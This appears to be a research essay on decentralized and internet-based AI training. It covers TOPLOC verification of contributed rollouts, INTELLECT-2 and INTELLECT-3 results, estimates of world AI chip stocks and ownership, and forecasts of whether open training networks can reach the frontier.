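A dishonest contributor could save money by running a smaller model or cutting answers short. Prime Intellect's defense, TOPLOC, exploits how much faster it is to check a text than to write it. A model generates tokens one after another, but it can process a finished text all at once.

While generating, each machine saves a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values every 32 tokens, which slows it by about 1%. A trusted validator runs the finished text through the correct model and compares the results, up to 100 times faster than the text was generated. It can check a random selection, since contributors don't know which rollouts it will choose. Further checks cover other ways to cheat:

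- An answer has to end at the length limit or with an end marker to which the model gave a probability above 10%. This prevents contributors from stopping early to save work.
- The token probabilities must look like those of text that the full model wrote. Text from a smaller model contains too many tokens that the full model finds unlikely.
- A formula based on the machine's address and the round number selects the problems, so contributors can't pick easy ones.

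Contributors who fail a check lose their reward, and the network removes their machines. Verification usually took less than a minute.

This is a more direct test than Gauntlet, the system behind Covenant-72B, which estimates from noisy samples whether a contribution improved the model. But TOPLOC mainly verifies the text. The contributors' machines also calculated the scores, and the checks in the paper only require a score to fall within set bounds. A contributor who ran the model honestly but marked wrong answers as correct might have gone unnoticed.

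### Modest gains from INTELLECT-2

The table compares the finished model with the one it started from. AIME is a mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench tests programming, GPQA covers graduate-level science, and IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions.

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 76.6 | 78.8 | +2.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 64.8 | 64.9 | +0.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 66.1 | 67.8 | +1.7 |
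| GPQA-Diamond | 66.3 | 66.8 | +0.5 |
| IFEval | 83.4 | 81.5 | −1.9 |

AIME has 30 problems a year, so the largest gain is less than one problem. The model also didn't learn to keep to a requested answer length, which was one of the aims of the run, though its rewards on the training problems rose significantly. Jaghouar and colleagues point out that QwQ-32B had already had extensive reinforcement learning, which left less room for improvement. The run shows that strangers' machines can supply usable rollouts for a 32-billion-parameter model, but without a matching run in a single cluster, it can't show whether the model learned as much per unit of compute as it would have there.

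### INTELLECT-3's single cluster

Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, on 512 H200 GPUs in one cluster. The model has 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of which are active on each token. For reinforcement learning, the company used 16 servers to update the model and 44 to generate rollouts.

Prime Intellect doesn't give a reason for using one cluster in either the technical report or the release announcement, *INTELLECT-3*. Convenience may have played a part, because the company already needed a tightly connected cluster for the stage before reinforcement learning, when it trained the model on example answers using ordinary synchronized training on all 512 GPUs. It kept the asynchronous design, which it calls the only practical way to train efficiently on long tasks, and says the software can work across several clusters.

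The run achieved larger gains than INTELLECT-2. Its model scored 90.8% on AIME 2024 and 69.3% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 84.6% and 61.5% for GLM-4.5-Air, which the Chinese developer Z.ai had made from the same base model. Better training problems, a different starting point and the extra stage of example answers could all have contributed to the larger gains, so the comparison with INTELLECT-2 is weak evidence about the effect of centralization.

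### The share of compute that goes to rollouts

The more of its compute a developer uses for rollouts, the more it can spread out. The best public figures are for Reflection's Beam, which used about 294,000 GPU-days for reinforcement learning and 135,000 for pretraining. Rollouts took four-fifths of the reinforcement learning compute, or about 55% of the total.

Generation takes up a larger share of chip time (GPU-days) than of arithmetic (FLOP), and the difference can be large. Epoch AI explains that generation speed depends on how fast chips can read from memory, so the chips spend much of their time below peak speed.

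There is less evidence about the largest developers. In Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, Will Brown of Prime Intellect says that reinforcement learning usually takes most of the compute in large-scale post-training (all training after pretraining). His claim does not cover how much compute post-training takes relative to pretraining, and his company sells post-training tools. Epoch AI forecasts that much of the compute in its 10 GW design would in practice go to rollouts and synthetic data.

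It is also unclear whether large developers already generate rollouts at several sites. According to Jaghouar and colleagues, Meta used asynchronous reinforcement learning for Llama 4, so it had separated generation from training, but both may have run at the same site. The network would not be a major obstacle. Over a 5-gigabit-per-second link, the upper end of what Google used in its four-region test, the weights of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would arrive in 36 minutes, about as long as one and a half of INTELLECT-3's training steps.

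### Racks, servers and home computers

One objection is that a model too large for one machine needs tightly linked chips even to generate text. If so, a developer could spread rollouts over several data centers but not over home computers.

Medium-sized models can generate rollouts on a single server instead of a rack. For INTELLECT-3, each eight-GPU server generated rollouts independently, and output grew in proportion to the number of servers. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would also fit on one such server at one byte per parameter. A 10-trillion-parameter model, like one Musk says xAI is training, would need nine such servers or about half of a Vera Rubin rack.

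Even then, rollouts don't need the speed that racks provide for customers. DeepSeek-V3's theoretical limit on its original network is 67 tokens per second. At that speed, an attempt of 65,536 tokens (INTELLECT-3's maximum) would take 16 minutes, less than one training step. Racks may generate rollouts more cheaply, but ordinary servers with a fast network can generate them quickly enough.

Home computers are much further from meeting the requirements. Jaghouar and colleagues suggest splitting large models over several consumer machines in a pipeline, and Prime Intellect used pipelines in SYNTHETIC-2, a project to generate training data. At two bytes per parameter, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would need 14 machines with four RTX 3090s each. Each machine would have to download 96 gigabytes of new weights, which takes about two hours at 100 megabits per second, or five training steps. If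 every hop between machines took 30 milliseconds, each token would take at least

14 × 0.03 = 0.42 seconds.

An attempt of 10,000 tokens would then take 70 minutes, and one of 65,536 tokens would take 7.6 hours, or 18 training steps. The pipeline could work on many attempts at once, so its total output might still be reasonable. But counting the download, even the shorter attempts would be about eight steps old when they finished, which is the limit Prime Intellect set for INTELLECT-3. The longer attempts would be far past that limit.

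Longer tasks add another difficulty because the model often has to run software as it works. For INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect prepared more than 20,000 software packages and ran thousands of isolated test environments at once. INTELLECT-2's contributors ran only simple programs on their own machines, and Jaghouar and colleagues say that more complex coding tasks would need stronger isolation. A network could keep the test environments in a data center and have contributors only generate text, but this would add another delay each time the model used a tool.

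## Who owns AI compute and where it stands

Spreading training over many sites or owners helps only if enough chips exist outside the largest site, and they do. Since 2024, the largest site has held only about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity. But five companies own most of the world's capacity, and they already have their own customers and products to use it for.

### The world stock of AI chips

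Chip designers don't publish complete sales figures, so Epoch AI estimates the world total mainly from their revenue. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. NVIDIA's chips provide about two-thirds of the capacity, and the company reported $111.0 billion of revenue from computing hardware in the nine months to October 2025. Researchers use NVIDIA's comments to investors to divide this revenue among chip models. Then

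number of chips = revenue from a model ÷ its average price.

For example, Epoch AI puts sales of the B300, one of NVIDIA's newer GPUs, at about $23.3 billion for the third quarter of 2025. At $43,000 each, that is 541,000 chips. A B300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so these chips count as 1.37 million H100-equivalents.

Google gets most of its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, whose revenue serves the same purpose. Amazon's Trainium chips are the least certain part of the total. Large sites that use them set a minimum for the Trainium estimate, but the rest of it depends on indirect evidence. Most of Epoch AI's ranges extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate. The total leaves out chips from smaller designers and doesn't subtract retired chips, though retirements matter little while sales are growing so fast.

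Published totals differ because they cover different chips and dates. An article from December 2025 gave 15.7 million H100-equivalents, counting only NVIDIA, Google and Amazon chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimated that all five designers had sold roughly 20 million by the end of that year. It estimated that only 16 million were running, assuming a chip takes about three months to start running after it is sold.

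The total is now much higher. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Chips sold by mid-2025 came to 12.6 million H100-equivalents, so the total would be about 33 million by mid-2026 if growth continued at that rate. Epoch AI also finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The industry added 3.9 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2025. If it added 2.5 times as many in the third quarter of 2026, the total reached about 43 million by the end of that September.

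That last figure is an extrapolation and could be off by many millions, but the growth in Google's TPU shipments supports it. Broadcom delivered TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, up from about 0.8 million a year earlier, which is also 2.5-fold growth. The TPUs delivered in that quarter of 2026 alone exceed Epoch AI's estimate for all AI chips sold in 2022 and 2023.

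### The largest site's share

The table compares the largest site with the world's stock of AI chips at various dates. The stock includes only chips sold at least three months before each date, to allow time for installation.

| End of | Largest site | H100-equivalents at the site | World stock (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 3.6 | 2.8% |
| March 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 6.9 | 2.9% |
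| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 | 9.6 | 3.1% |
| September 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 | 12.6 | 2.4% |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 16.5 | 2.8% |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 | 20.2 | 3.4% |
| September 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | about 33 | 3.4% |

Colossus 2's latest figure of 1,475,000 is also between 3% and 4% of the estimated stock.

The December 2025 article gave a lower share, under 2%, because Epoch AI counted about 300,000 H100-equivalents at New Carlisle. Later records show that the site had 470,000 by that month, which would be 3% of the article's total.

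The record site's share of the world stock may be rising slowly, but the increase is well within the error of the estimates. A rise would fit the growth rates, since the record site has been growing about 3.3-fold a year and the world stock grew 2.6-fold in the latest year. If both rates continued, the share would rise by about a quarter each year and take more than four years to reach 10%.

### Five main owners

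At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Analysts call these companies hyperscalers because their data center networks are very large. Google had the most compute because it adds its own TPUs to the GPUs it buys.

Of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then, the five would have held about 14 million. Chinese companies had about 1.2 million and SpaceXAI around 0.6 million. That leaves about 4 million, or a fifth of the total, for everyone else, including specialist cloud providers. Epoch AI has no complete breakdown of this remainder.

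"Ownership" here means roughly who controls the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company that provides them, and some jointly owned chips entirely to the technology company involved. Meta's Hyperion site, for example, will partly belong to outside investors. Hyperscalers also rent from others, as Microsoft does when it obtains capacity from specialist providers and rents it out to its own customers.

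In the older cluster dataset described earlier, companies overtook governments and universities, as the private share of known capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025 (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025, *GPU Clusters*). Private capacity grew by 2.7 times a year and public capacity by 1.8 times. The largest known public system in May 2025, the US government's El Capitan, had less than a quarter of the performance of xAI's Colossus. Companies have more reason than public laboratories to keep their clusters secret, so the true private share was probably higher.

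One company's sites can together have much more computing capacity than the world's largest single site. In early June 2026, Epoch AI had records of 13 working Google sites in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The largest of these had 310,000. Meta's Prometheus, the largest site in the world at the time, had 760,000. Google could therefore assemble far more capacity by linking its sites than any company had in one place, though many of its chips were in use for other work.

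### Developers that rent their chips

Two of the largest AI developers own very little of this hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five developers were using in December 2025, based on financial filings, analysts' reports and the developers' statements about power capacity. The table also shows who owned most of the chips.

| Developer | Millions of H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main owners |
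|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceXAI |

These add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million thought to be running. The rest served other cloud customers and products such as search, advertising and content recommendations. The developers' share includes inference, which used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Research and development used the other half.

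OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Most of that growth reflected the expansion of the whole industry. The world's total AI compute grew about 13-fold over the same two years, so OpenAI's share rose only from about 6.5% to 8.6%.

Renting is common even at the largest sites. Four sites have held the record for computing capacity since June 2025, and only Prometheus is used solely by its owner. Anthropic uses Amazon's New Carlisle site, and OpenAI and Microsoft share Microsoft's site near Atlanta. Cursor and Anthropic use part of Colossus 2.

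Anthropic also rents from smaller providers and from a direct competitor. It shares Fluidstack's Lake Mariner site with the Emirati company G42. Fluidstack is a specialist cloud provider. Anthropic is also now listed as the user of about 280,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1, where xAI trained Grok 4. SpaceX, which has since acquired xAI, also rents some of its capacity to Google.

Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In a securities filing that November, it disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). Spending that much at the third-quarter rate would take more than 22 years, so Anthropic is counting on enormous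 growth in its business.

A developer doesn't need to own chips to train a frontier model, but it does need enough revenue or investment to reserve them in huge numbers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both shown interest in owning more of their hardware, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026.

### National shares

About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The estimate uses customs records and includes Chinese-made chips. Pilz and colleagues' cluster data put the US share at about three-quarters and China's at 15% in May 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026) cautions that cluster data for China are a lower bound, because owners there disclose little about their systems.

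China's share is smaller when compute is counted by owner. Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from 244,000 in early 2024, according to Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, which cites Epoch AI. Despite this growth, their share of the world stock fell from about 10% to 6%. US export controls restricted their access to the fastest chips during this period, and Huawei has since become China's leading source of compute.

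The 6% figure for China's share leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a central estimate of 660,000. Including them would raise China's share to between 7% and 14%, with a central estimate of 9%. The world total would not change, because the designers' sales figures already include these chips.

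Even a complete count of chips by location wouldn't show who can use them, because Chinese companies can rent capacity abroad and US companies own data centers in other countries.

### What decides where data centers go

Power has been the main obstacle to building in the United States. In 2024 IFP, a US think tank, wrote that worldwide demand from AI data centers could grow by more than 130 GW by 2030, while US generation was forecast to grow by only 30 GW. New transmission lines and connections for power plants could take ten years. IFP recommended generating power on site, starting with spare capacity at nuclear plants and with gas turbines, and warned that most new AI capacity might otherwise have to be built abroad.

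Most of it has stayed in the United States so far, as the 72% share shows, but that share covers the whole period since 2022 and may not reflect a recent shift. Some foreign sites are becoming very large. A site at Nusajaya in Malaysia had about 280,000 H100-equivalents by early 2026. G42's Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates, built for OpenAI, was due to reach 2 million in January 2028, which is more than any site has now.

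Fiber affects which sites can work together. According to IFP, Microsoft made a deal with the network operator Lumen for more bandwidth between its data centers. Lumen then reserved a tenth of the worldwide capacity of Corning, the largest fiber cable manufacturer. But new fiber costs little compared with a gigawatt site, so a company is more likely to extend its network to a place with power than to choose a place because it already has fiber.

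Construction also depends on finance. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that the five hyperscalers' capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. To keep expanding at that pace, they would have to use savings, borrow, or bring in partners. In August, Epoch AI concluded from a case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Money alone can't end the chip shortage. In late 2025, the tightest constraint on chip production was probably high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from three companies.

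Local opposition has also become an obstacle to building data centers. On November 3, 2026, US voters sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures that would restrict construction in 10 states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026), the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

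A developer that loses a local vote can look for another town, so these measures may move construction more than they reduce it. They could still cause delays, and they make sites that already have permission and power more valuable. A company that can link its sites has more choice of location, because it doesn't need any one community to accept several gigawatts.

### Rented chips

People outside the large companies can rent data center chips by the hour. At Cruz's mid-2026 prices, a B200 costs about $6.25 an hour and an A100 costs $1.25. Per H100-equivalent hour, the B200 costs about $2.50 and the A100 about $4.00, although the two chips did about the same amount of useful work per dollar in Covenant-72B and Orion-100B.

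At these prices, renting enough chips for a run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $1.7 billion. Each B200 in Covenant-72B's run did roughly 500 trillion useful operations per second. At that rate, Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10¹² GPU-seconds, or about 116,000 B200s running for 100 days. Those chips would amount to about 290,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1% of the current world stock.

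It is doubtful that a newcomer could find that many. The size of the open rental market is uncertain, because Epoch AI can't tell whether the hyperscalers use more of their chips for cloud customers, for their own AI developers or for products such as advertising. Prices suggest that few chips go unwanted. Renting a B200 at $6.25 an hour for about eight months costs as much as buying one for $37,000, though the owner also has to pay for the server, building and electricity. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, according to Fortune. Open projects looking for short rentals have to compete with companies like Anthropic.

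### Idle and older data center chips

Epoch AI thinks a significant fraction of the world's AI compute could be idle for long periods, but nobody has measured how much. Sites typically average 60–80% of their maximum power draw. If that meant a fifth of the chips installed at the end of 2025 were idle, they would amount to 3.2 million H100-equivalents, several times the capacity of any single site at the time. This estimate is rough because a chip can draw less than its maximum power while working.

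Much of the idle time would also be hard for outsiders to use. Owners keep spare machines to replace ones that fail, so they would want any they rented out back at short notice. Renters can get steep discounts on those terms, but a training run would be interrupted often. The five hyperscalers, which own most of the chips, can also use idle chips for their own work.

Older chips could become a steadier source of compute. Epoch AI found that the typical data center chip is used for frontier training until about 3.9 years after its release, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. NVIDIA released the H100 in 2022, so it is now reaching that age. The table shows how many chips of each generation NVIDIA sold from 2022 to September 2025, including the A800 for China but not the H800 or H20. The last column shows the average price of a new chip divided by its speed.

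| Generation | Chips sold | H100-equivalents | Price when new | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 and A800 | 1.0 million | 0.3 million | $12,000 | $38,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 4.3 million | 4.3 million | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| B200 and B300 | 2.3 million | 5.7 million | $37,000–43,000 | $15,000–17,000 |

A100-generation chips make up less than 1% of today's estimated stock of AI compute, too little to matter much. H100-generation chips make up about a tenth, and each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. These chips would be the largest new supply open to independent groups if owners began to sell or rent them cheaply.

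Owners may prefer to keep older chips. A chip that is no longer competitive for frontier training can still serve customers, and many older chip models remain in wide use. The price of electricity also limits how cheap old chips can become to use. A B200 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as an A100, so at some point running the old chip costs more than renting a new one for the same amount of computation.

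### Consumer graphics cards

Epoch AI's world total counts only dedicated AI chips, so it excludes the graphics cards in home computers. How much computing power those cards could add is unknown, because it depends on how many owners have a suitable card and would let a network use it for long periods. Researchers with small budgets still use such cards. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) found that the number of academic papers mentioning the RTX 4090, a consumer card, rose 9% to 6,557, while mentions of the older RTX 3090 fell 23%.

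Memory limits what each card can do. An RTX 3090 has 24 gigabytes, less than a third as much as an H100. Storing the 13.4 terabytes that DiLoCo needs for one copy of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about 560 RTX 3090s, compared with 168 H100s. An operator can put 168 H100s in a few racks with fast connections, but the 560 RTX 3090s would be scattered over hundreds of homes and would have to exchange activations at every step.

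Consumer cards are cheap for a network to use because their owners already bought them for other purposes. The network only has to pay enough to cover electricity and some reward, or it can rely on volunteers. But extra cards help only if the network can use them, and Pluralis-8B already had more willing contributors than places.

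## Forecasts for open training networks, and what they mean for regulation

Epoch AI calculated in December 2025 that the largest internet training runs were still around 1,000 times smaller than frontier runs. The internet runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs had grown about fivefold a year. Epoch AI expected internet runs to keep growing but not to reach the frontier this decade, mainly because it doubted that open networks could gather enough chips.

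### How long catching up would take

If both growth rates held, internet runs would gain on the frontier by a factor of 20 ÷ 5 = 4 every year. The gap would close after

years = ln(gap) ÷ ln(4).

Closing a 1,000-fold gap would take 6.91 ÷ 1.39 = 5.0 years, until the end of 2030. Epoch AI's estimate of five and a half years would fit a gap of about 2,000-fold. Both estimates are reasonable, since Grok 4 used about 1,700 times as much compute as Consilience.

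The result depends much more on the growth rate. If internet runs grew tenfold a year instead of 20-fold, closing a 1,000-fold gap would take ten years, and at fivefold a year they would never catch up.

Growth of 20-fold a year is easiest to sustain from a tiny base, because each year's run costs 20 times as much as the last. Renting hardware for the 24 or so participants active at a time in Covenant-72B would have cost about $2.7 million over the whole run. At the same prices, a run 20 times larger would cost $53 million, and one 400 times larger over $1 billion. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) estimated that the most prominent startups in the field had raised about $145 million between them. At mid-2026 prices, that would rent enough B200s for about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a twelfth of the estimated training compute for Grok 4.

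Epoch AI is more optimistic about slow connections. INTELLECT-1 reduced its traffic only by merging every 100 steps and sending 8-bit numbers. Sending 4-bit numbers, and only a quarter of them, would cut traffic another eightfold, enough for a model eight times larger. That model would also need eight times as much text, so training it would take 64 times the compute.

Participants could also keep training during a merge. In INTELLECT-1 they trained for 38 minutes between merges, and Epoch AI puts each merge at 7 minutes. With a model *n* times as large, a merge would take *n* times as long. Epoch AI assumes that the cluster would grow too, which would shorten the training between merges by a factor of *n*^0.7. The merge stays hidden behind the training as long as

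7 × *n* ≤ 38 ÷ *n*^0.7,

which allows a model about 2.7 times as large. Epoch AI uses a more cautious factor of two, or four times the compute. Together with the 64-fold gain, this would permit a run of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, still only 3% of Grok 4's. Covenant-72B has since shown that much stronger compression works, but the penalty for training many copies would offset part of any gain.

### Folding@home and Bitcoin as yardsticks

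To judge how large an open network could become, Epoch AI looked at two existing networks that pool computers from many owners. (It also considered idle data center chips, whose number nobody has measured.)

Folding@home is a volunteer project that simulates how proteins move. At its peak it reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, that comes to

2.43 × 10¹⁸ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

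This is similar to the training compute of GPT-4 or Llama 3, and about a twenty-fourth of Grok 4's.

The calculation assumes that every chip does useful training at full speed for 100 days. At 30% utilization, the total falls to about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The peak was also brief, coming in early 2020 when interest in the coronavirus brought a surge of volunteers. Kryś and colleagues caution against translating Folding@home's speed directly to AI, because the workloads are very different. Simulations can run largely independently on each machine, whereas training has to combine the work of all the machines.

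On the other hand, the same number of volunteers could offer more computing power now than Folding@home had in 2020. At its peak, Folding@home had about 280,000 GPUs, which provided 94% of its computing power, according to Kryś and colleagues. That works out to only 8 trillion operations per second for each GPU, and newer graphics cards are much faster. The harder problem would be using so many machines at once, since Pluralis-8B had room for about 60.

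Bitcoin pays its participants, called miners, in newly created coins for solving numerical puzzles. Epoch AI estimated the value of their equipment from a mining company's costs. The network could make about 943 × 10¹⁸ guesses per second, and each 10¹⁸ of capacity cost $30 million to build:

943 × $30 million ≈ $28 billion.

Epoch AI rounds this to $30 billion and says it would pay for an AI site of about a gigawatt. This roughly matches its standard rate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, once cooling is included. Such a site could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six times the compute used to train Grok 4.

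This comparison is about money, because Bitcoin's machines can't train models. Bitcoin also has advantages that a training network lacks. Miners don't need fast connections to one another, and anyone can check a solution almost instantly. Miners also earn coins they can sell immediately, while a half-trained model may never earn anything. $30 billion is no longer an exceptional sum in AI. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure reached an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*.

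Alexander Long, the founder of Pluralis, made a more favorable comparison based on electricity in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024). He put Bitcoin's average consumption in 2022 at 17 gigawatts. The 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would draw 0.24 gigawatts, about 70 times less. He concluded that a network that pays its participants can assemble far more computing power than any company has.

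That gap has since narrowed. Colossus 2 has 1.25 gigawatts of IT power, and Bitcoin's consumption in 2022 was only 14 times that. A payment scheme as successful as Bitcoin's would also attract far less AI hardware than Long's figure suggests, because an AI site costs 19 times as much per gigawatt as Bitcoin's machines. On the assumptions behind Epoch AI's $28 billion figure, those machines would draw about 14 gigawatts, or one gigawatt for every $2 billion.

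From these two yardsticks, Epoch AI estimated that training networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger. Longer runs would bring the increase in training compute to between 50-fold and 5,000-fold. Epoch AI wrote that growth could therefore continue at its current rate for three to six years, but at 20-fold a year it would use up that room sooner:

ln(50) ÷ ln(20) ≈ 1.3 years

ln(5,000) ÷ ln(20) ≈ 2.8 years.

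The longer period seems to come from using the fourfold rate at which the gap closes instead of the 20-fold rate at which the runs grow. If so, Epoch AI's own yardsticks imply that growth will slow between spring 2027 and late 2028, well before internet runs could catch up. These yardsticks aren't firm limits, because the same money buys more computing as chips improve.

### How the forecast compares with 2026

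A 20-fold increase from Consilience's 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP would have produced a training run over the internet of about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the end of 2026. The largest completed run with a known total, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, a twelfth as much. That run was already in progress when Epoch AI published its forecast, and the later runs with known totals were much smaller.

Teutonic-I's total compute is unknown. To match the predicted figure, its participants would have needed to run about 1,900 B200s throughout the 70-day contest, and most of that computing would have gone into models that lost.

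Growth was already slower before 2026. Between INTELLECT-1 in December 2024 and the announcement of Covenant-72B in March 2026, the largest known total rose eightfold, or about fivefold a year, which is no faster than the frontier trend. The record depends on so few runs that one well-funded project could return growth to the 20-fold trend, but there has been no sign of one yet.

Grok 4 is still the largest known training run as of September 2026, and the gap between it and internet training runs remains about 1,000-fold. If frontier runs have kept growing fivefold a year in secret, the gap is now about 10,000-fold. Closing it would take 6.6 years even if internet training returned to growing 20-fold a year.

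Forecasts of parameter counts have looked more accurate. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 409*, predicted a run with 70 to 100 billion parameters by December 2025, and Covenant-72B was under way by then. Orion-100B later passed 100 billion parameters, but it used about 700 times less compute than Covenant-72B. Parameter count is a poor measure of a training run's scale because a run with many parameters may stop after two days.

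Announcements are even less reliable. In April 2026, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described plans to train a trillion-parameter model on the part of Bittensor that Covenant AI had left. The resulting model, Teutonic-I, came out in August with 8.6 billion parameters. greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* describes a planned successor with 110 billion parameters, only about 7.3 billion of which are used on each token. The published starting version had random weights and would need to train on about 11 trillion tokens to match Covenant-72B's training compute.

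### The case for open networks

Long's main argument is economic. Only a handful of companies and governments can afford frontier training. Some developers release their models for free, but he expects this to end because a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model eventually has to recover the money. Volunteers can't supply enough compute, so a network has to pay its participants.

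He proposes to pay them with shares in the model, in proportion to the compute they contribute. Pluralis wants a model that nobody can extract because the shares would be worth little if anyone could copy the finished model and run it more cheaply in a data center.

In 2024, Long acknowledged that no system yet met all the technical requirements, which include withstanding malicious participants without relying on a central server. Pluralis-8B came closer in 2026, but it still depended on Pluralis's own machines.

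Long (2024), in *Decentralized Training Looms*, also answered four common objections. The table sets his replies beside what later runs have shown.

| Objection | Long's reply | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The internet is too slow | Pipelines and compression can remove most of the slowdown | Orion-100B trained at about 65% of data center speed, excluding merges |
| Home devices are too small | Most layers fit on a consumer GPU, and software can split the rest | Pluralis-8B accepted single GPUs with 24 GB of memory |
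| It will always cost more | A better model matters more than a cheaper one | No open network has trained a model near the frontier |
| The network can't get big enough | Small, useful models can attract participants first | Pluralis-8B had more applicants than places |

On cost, he replies that scattered machines could use cheap power in places too small for a data center and don't need the cooling that he says makes up about 40% of a data center's operating costs. More importantly, he argues that the best model attracts most of the users, so a network could recover a higher training cost if its model were better. That works only if the network can assemble more compute than any company, and no network has come close to doing so.

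Jake Brukhman, another prominent supporter, has a financial interest in the outcome. He founded and heads CoinFund, a venture capital firm focused on blockchains. *Our Investment in Pluralis*, by Brukhman, Braathen and Sharma, announced that CoinFund had funded Pluralis in 2024 and was co-leading its next investment round. Fortune (2025) described the bet as a long shot.

In *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, Brukhman (2026) presents open networks as a third competitor that is closing the gap faster than either the United States or China. He also argues that these networks could solve an economic problem facing China's developers of open models. He says about 80% of US AI startups build on those models. The known training runs don't support his claim about speed. Another of his claims, reported by Live Bitcoin News, is better supported. He says the world has enough ordinary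 GPUs and the obstacle is a lack of suitable algorithms. Pluralis-8B had a surplus of applicants, which fits that view.

Open networks could be useful even if they don't match frontier models. Kryś and colleagues suggest that these networks could train on private data, such as conversations or recordings from cars, without requiring its owners to give it to a developer. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark imagines models trained over the internet running on people's devices while proprietary models dominate in the cloud.

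### The case against

One objection is that the largest companies can use the same advances. Kryś and colleagues expect them to adopt any method from open networks that works better than their own. DiLoCo came from Google DeepMind. A technique that lets strangers train a model together over slow links also lets a company connect its sites more cheaply, and the company starts with more chips and better links. Epoch AI expects that the big companies won't need to train over the internet, because they can afford more efficient data centers.

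Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. An open training network that grew more slowly than this would fall further behind the industry, even if it set records for such networks.

Some researchers doubt the whole approach of pretraining over the internet. Cruz, whose company trained Orion-100B, recalls a debate in which a leading researcher compared it to "fighting gravity". Cruz sees the speed of the Orion-100B run as his answer to that objection. He also criticizes networks like Covenant-72B's, in which every participant holds a complete model. He argues that this requirement excludes almost everyone and that adding participants brings diminishing returns after a couple of dozen. His alternative, splitting the model among participants, avoids the first problem but has not yet produced a fully trained large model.

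A public project can train an open model on ordinary hardware, although supporters of open networks often present them as the way to keep powerful models open. Marin, a research project that began at Stanford University, started training a model with 535 billion parameters in August 2026, and it publishes its code, data and results as it goes. The foundation of NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife donated computing for the run, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that Marin planned to use 11 of NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks (792 GPUs) for about three months, totalling 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is more than five times Covenant-72B's compute.

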